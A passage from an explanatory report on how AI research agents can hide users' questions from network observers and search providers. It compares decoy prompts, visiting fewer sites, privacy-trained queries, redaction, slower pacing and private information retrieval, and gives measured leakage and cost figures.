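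Jeong and colleagues tested this kind of decoy against their network observer, which sees site names but no queries. A language model wrote false prompts related to the real one but with a different goal or subject. For a prompt about recognising depression in a friend and finding medical help, an example decoy is about whether yoga or meditation does more for sleep. The agent researches all the prompts at the same time and gives the user only the real report.

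The observer then tried to reconstruct the real prompt from the combined list of sites. In one version of the test, Jeong and colleagues kept the real visits in their original order and mixed in the decoys' visits at random. In the other, they shuffled all the visits.

| Decoys | Function, real order kept | Function, all shuffled | Topic, real order kept | Topic, all shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
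| 0 | 0.770 | not applicable | 0.520 | not applicable |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.725 | 0.420 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.645 | 0.685 | 0.420 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0.565 | 0.650 | 0.395 | 0.465 |

An observer who saw only one or two sites per prompt still scored 0.345 on function, so decoys could plausibly remove at most the 0.425 above that level. Five decoys removed about half of that 0.425 when the real visits kept their order, and just over a quarter when everything was shuffled.

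Shuffling was supposed to strengthen the defence, but the observer scored higher with it in every comparison. Jeong and colleagues don't explain why. The observer may have summarised the general theme of a shuffled list, which would partly match the real prompt because the decoys covered related subjects. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 20 test prompts. It may also have contributed to the rise in the functional score from one decoy to three, which adds up to less than one point across all 20 prompts.

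The observer had to name a single prompt, but one who knew about the decoys might separate the visits into six tasks and list them all. Even if every task looked equally plausible, five decoys would leave only log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of uncertainty. If the observer had started with 1,024 equally likely questions, or 10 bits of uncertainty, the trace would still have revealed about 7.4 bits. Hiding all 10 bits would take 1,023 decoy research sessions, each as believable as the real one.

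Some real sessions would be hard to disguise with decoys. If an observer knows that a network belongs to MediConn, the one session that names MediConn will stand out among five decoys about other companies. Sessions that include facts from private files are also hard to disguise, because the decoy writer has to invent equally specific details for every false task.

Decoys also don't remove the real visits from the record. An observer searching for anyone who reads about bankruptcy will still find the user, who can only say that the visits might have been decoys. Decoys could also draw suspicion to her over subjects she never wanted to read about. Peddinti and Saxena mention this problem with TrackMeNot, which could generate queries about topics like drug use or bombings.

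### Decoys over a week

If a user asks about her religion every week, changing the decoys each time won't hide it for long, because only her religion will keep recurring. Jeong and colleagues therefore also tried decoys that suggested a consistent but false user. Their system estimated the real user's traits from keywords, chose an invented person who differed in traits such as religion or politics, and wrote decoys that this person might send.

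The observer's median score for occupational traits fell from 0.898 to 0.679. It fell much less for demographic traits (from 0.444 to 0.408) and psychological traits (from 0.525 to 0.503), and did not fall for habits and lifestyle. The trace still contained the real prompts, so an observer could learn from them.

### Visiting fewer sites

Decoys add a lot of work because the agent has to carry out the false research too. GPT Researcher, the main agent in these tests, opened an average of 146 pages for each prompt in the set used to test decoys. With five decoys of similar length, it would open about 875 pages to produce one useful report. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge the extra time and bandwidth but only partly measured them.

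The researchers' other defence reduces the number of sites in the trace. They limited the share of sites available and had a language model rate how well each report would help a reader meet the research goals.

| Share of sites | Rated quality of the report | Function | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.55 | 0.770 | 0.520 |
| 40% | 8.50 | 0.765 | 0.515 |
| 20% | 8.60 | 0.725 | 0.475 |
| 10% | 8.54 | 0.610 | 0.395 |
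| 5% | 8.32 | 0.530 | 0.335 |
| 2% | 7.65 | 0.345 | 0.275 |

When the agent visited seven sites instead of its usual 70, the report's rating was almost unchanged, and the observer's topic score fell to 0.395, the same as with five decoys. The functional score was only slightly higher than with decoys. On these scores, visiting seven sites gives similar protection to a run with five decoys, which would visit roughly 420.

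The quality ratings are weaker evidence than the leakage scores. A language model can give a clear, well-organised report a high rating while missing a factual error. The test prompts also came from a 2014 collection, so the agent's model may have been able to answer many of them without searching. That could explain why even reports based on one or two sites scored 7.65. The missing sites might matter much more for a question about last week's news.

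The paper also doesn't make clear how an agent would choose the right seven sites in advance. If it had to visit all 70 to find the best ones, the network operator would see all 70.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that an agent could sometimes rely on large general sites such as Wikipedia, or answer from its model without searching. A network operator who sees only that the agent visited Wikipedia learns little about what it is researching. However, the people who run Wikipedia could still see which articles the agent opened, and an answer from the model alone may be out of date.

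### Saying less in each query

When the observer is a search provider, the text of the queries matters most. Gurung and colleagues found that telling a model to protect private information had inconsistent effects, so they trained their small agent to do it. The training rewarded the agent for progress on the task and penalised queries that, alone or combined with earlier ones, would help an observer infer private facts. Measuring the leakage directly after every query would have been resource-intensive, so they used a separate classifier to estimate it.

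| Measure | Before training | Trained for task success only | Trained for success and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with every sub-question right | 48.7% | 59.3% | 58.1% |
| Privacy leakage | 34.0% | 51.8% | 6.5% |
| Web queries per task | 3.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 |

Compared with training for task success alone, the privacy training reduced leakage from 51.8% to 6.5% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The resulting agent sent more queries than the untrained one but revealed far less.

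The share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% before training to 16.8% after it. The agent also sent more queries after training, so the number naming the company fell less sharply, from about 1.6 per task to about 0.9. One such query is enough to show an observer which company the research concerns, so the training probably hid the company's private facts better than its identity.

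The 6.5% also excludes intent leakage, so the observer may still have worked out many of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 found more in the untrained agent's queries than the observer model used for this figure did, so a more capable observer might recover more.

The untrained agent made some unnecessary queries, such as searching the public web for MediConn's password policy when the answer was in the company's own files. Leaving out that query loses nothing and makes the agent's trace more like that of the employee who already knows where to look.

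### Removing names and figures

A simpler approach is entity redaction, which replaces names, dates and figures in a query with general terms before it leaves the user's system. It needs no special training, but it can remove words the search needs to find relevant results.

In the MediConn task, an agent that left the 20% out of its query would search for security companies that publish any figure for malicious domains. Suppose ten companies do, all equally easy to find, and the agent opens five of their reports. It will find the right one only half the time, whereas a search with the figure might put the right report first. The agent could open all ten and compare the figures privately, but this takes more reading, and anyone watching the network would see ten visits.

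How much an agent can leave out of a query depends on what it is looking for. If it wants a public company's latest debt figure, it has to name the company or the search will be nearly useless, but it can usually leave out the reason for asking. Roh and colleagues' shopping agents often completed more tasks when the researchers removed irrelevant personal details from the agents' prompts, so some redaction may even improve results.

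Observers can also infer what redaction removes. If a query about "a healthcare company's 2025 password policy" comes from MediConn's network, an observer can tell which company it concerns. Several vague queries can together identify a company even if none does alone, which is why the privacy training also penalised combinations of queries.

### What slower searching hides

Slowing down might hide that an agent is searching, or what it is searching for. It has some chance of hiding the first, because short gaps between queries suggest an agent. In the DeepResearchGym logs, more than half of the gaps lasted ten seconds or less, and an agent that waited two minutes between queries would avoid this clue.

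A website could still recognise an agent that has slowed down by how it types and clicks, or by its browser's settings. Perfectly even gaps between queries would also be suspicious, and Firc and colleagues list unnaturally regular timing among the signs a search engine could use to detect automated queries. A person also rarely works through 140 pages without a break. Pace is unreliable evidence in both directions, as the slow Spotify agent showed.

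A slower agent sends the same queries and visits the same sites, so an observer who can connect them learns just as much about the question. Jeong and colleagues found no consistent benefit from giving their observer the time of each visit, which suggests that changing those times would do little to protect the prompt.

In Peddinti and Saxena's tests, the best classifiers found 93% of one user's real queries and 87% of another's from the words alone, but only 14% and 3% from the date and time alone. The lower figures understate what timing could reveal, because the classifiers weren't given the time since the previous query.

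Pacing could protect the question indirectly, by making it harder to tell which queries belong together. Suppose the agents in an office share one network address and start 60 tasks an hour, each with four queries. If the queries are ten seconds apart, a task lasts 30 seconds. The average number of tasks in progress is the rate at which they start multiplied by how long they last:

1 per minute × 0.5 minutes = 0.5.

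If the queries are two minutes apart, each task lasts six minutes and an average of six tasks are in progress at once. Consecutive queries often belong to different tasks, so the observer has to group them by subject rather than by timing. If only one agent uses the address, slowing it down doesn't mix its queries with any others.

### What slower searching costs

For a short search, the delay is modest. Four queries with two-minute gaps take six minutes. A research agent that makes 140 page visits at one every two minutes needs

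140 × 2 = 280 minutes,

or 4 hours 40 minutes. At one visit every two seconds, it would need 4 minutes 40 seconds. Adding five decoys of the same length, without increasing the overall pace, would bring the total to 28 hours.

The delay can also help an observer who wants to act before the research is finished. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, a tenth of the sites was enough for a functional score of 0.610. If the first 14 of 140 visits were equally revealing, an observer would have that much information after 28 minutes and more than four hours left to act, compared with about four minutes for the faster agent. In those four hours, a competitor could contact the owners of a hotel company before the buyer's agent had completed its report.

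### Private information retrieval

Private information retrieval (PIR) is a cryptographic way to hide a request without decoys or delays. It lets someone fetch an item from a database without the operator learning which item it was. The simplest method is to download the whole database and search it locally, which is impractical for the web.

A less demanding method uses two servers with identical copies. Suppose a user wants page 3 from a database of four pages:

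1. Her computer tosses a coin for each page to choose a random set, say pages 1 and 4.
2. It asks the first server to combine the pages in that set by a mathematical operation (XOR) in which anything included twice cancels out.
3. It asks the second server for the same set with page 3 added, so pages 1, 3 and 4. If page 3 had been in the first set, it would remove it instead.
4. It combines the two answers. Pages 1 and 4 cancel out, and page 3 remains.

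With two servers run by different operators, each operator sees only a random set of pages, which is equally likely whichever page the user wants. Neither operator alone can learn anything about the user's choice from this set, whereas a handful of decoys can protect only a few bits of information. The method fails if the two operators compare the requests they receive.

It also requires each server to process half the database, on average, for a single page. Single-server methods also have to include every page in the calculation, because the operator could rule out any page that was skipped. In 2010, Peddinti and Saxena considered such methods impractical because they required too much computing and communication. *X-Search* (2018) also calls them too demanding and proposes relying on a protected area inside Intel processors instead. This uses fewer resources, but users have to trust the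 hardware.

Private information retrieval (PIR) is harder to use for web search than for fetching a known page, because the user doesn't know which page she wants. The search engine would have to compare her query with billions of pages and rank the results without learning the query. Firc and colleagues add that PIR needs the server's cooperation. Search companies have little reason to cooperate, since they use query logs to improve their results and sell advertising.

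Even if a search engine offered PIR, it would protect only the search itself. Once the agent opened the pages it found, the websites' operators would see those visits, and a network operator could still record the sites' names.
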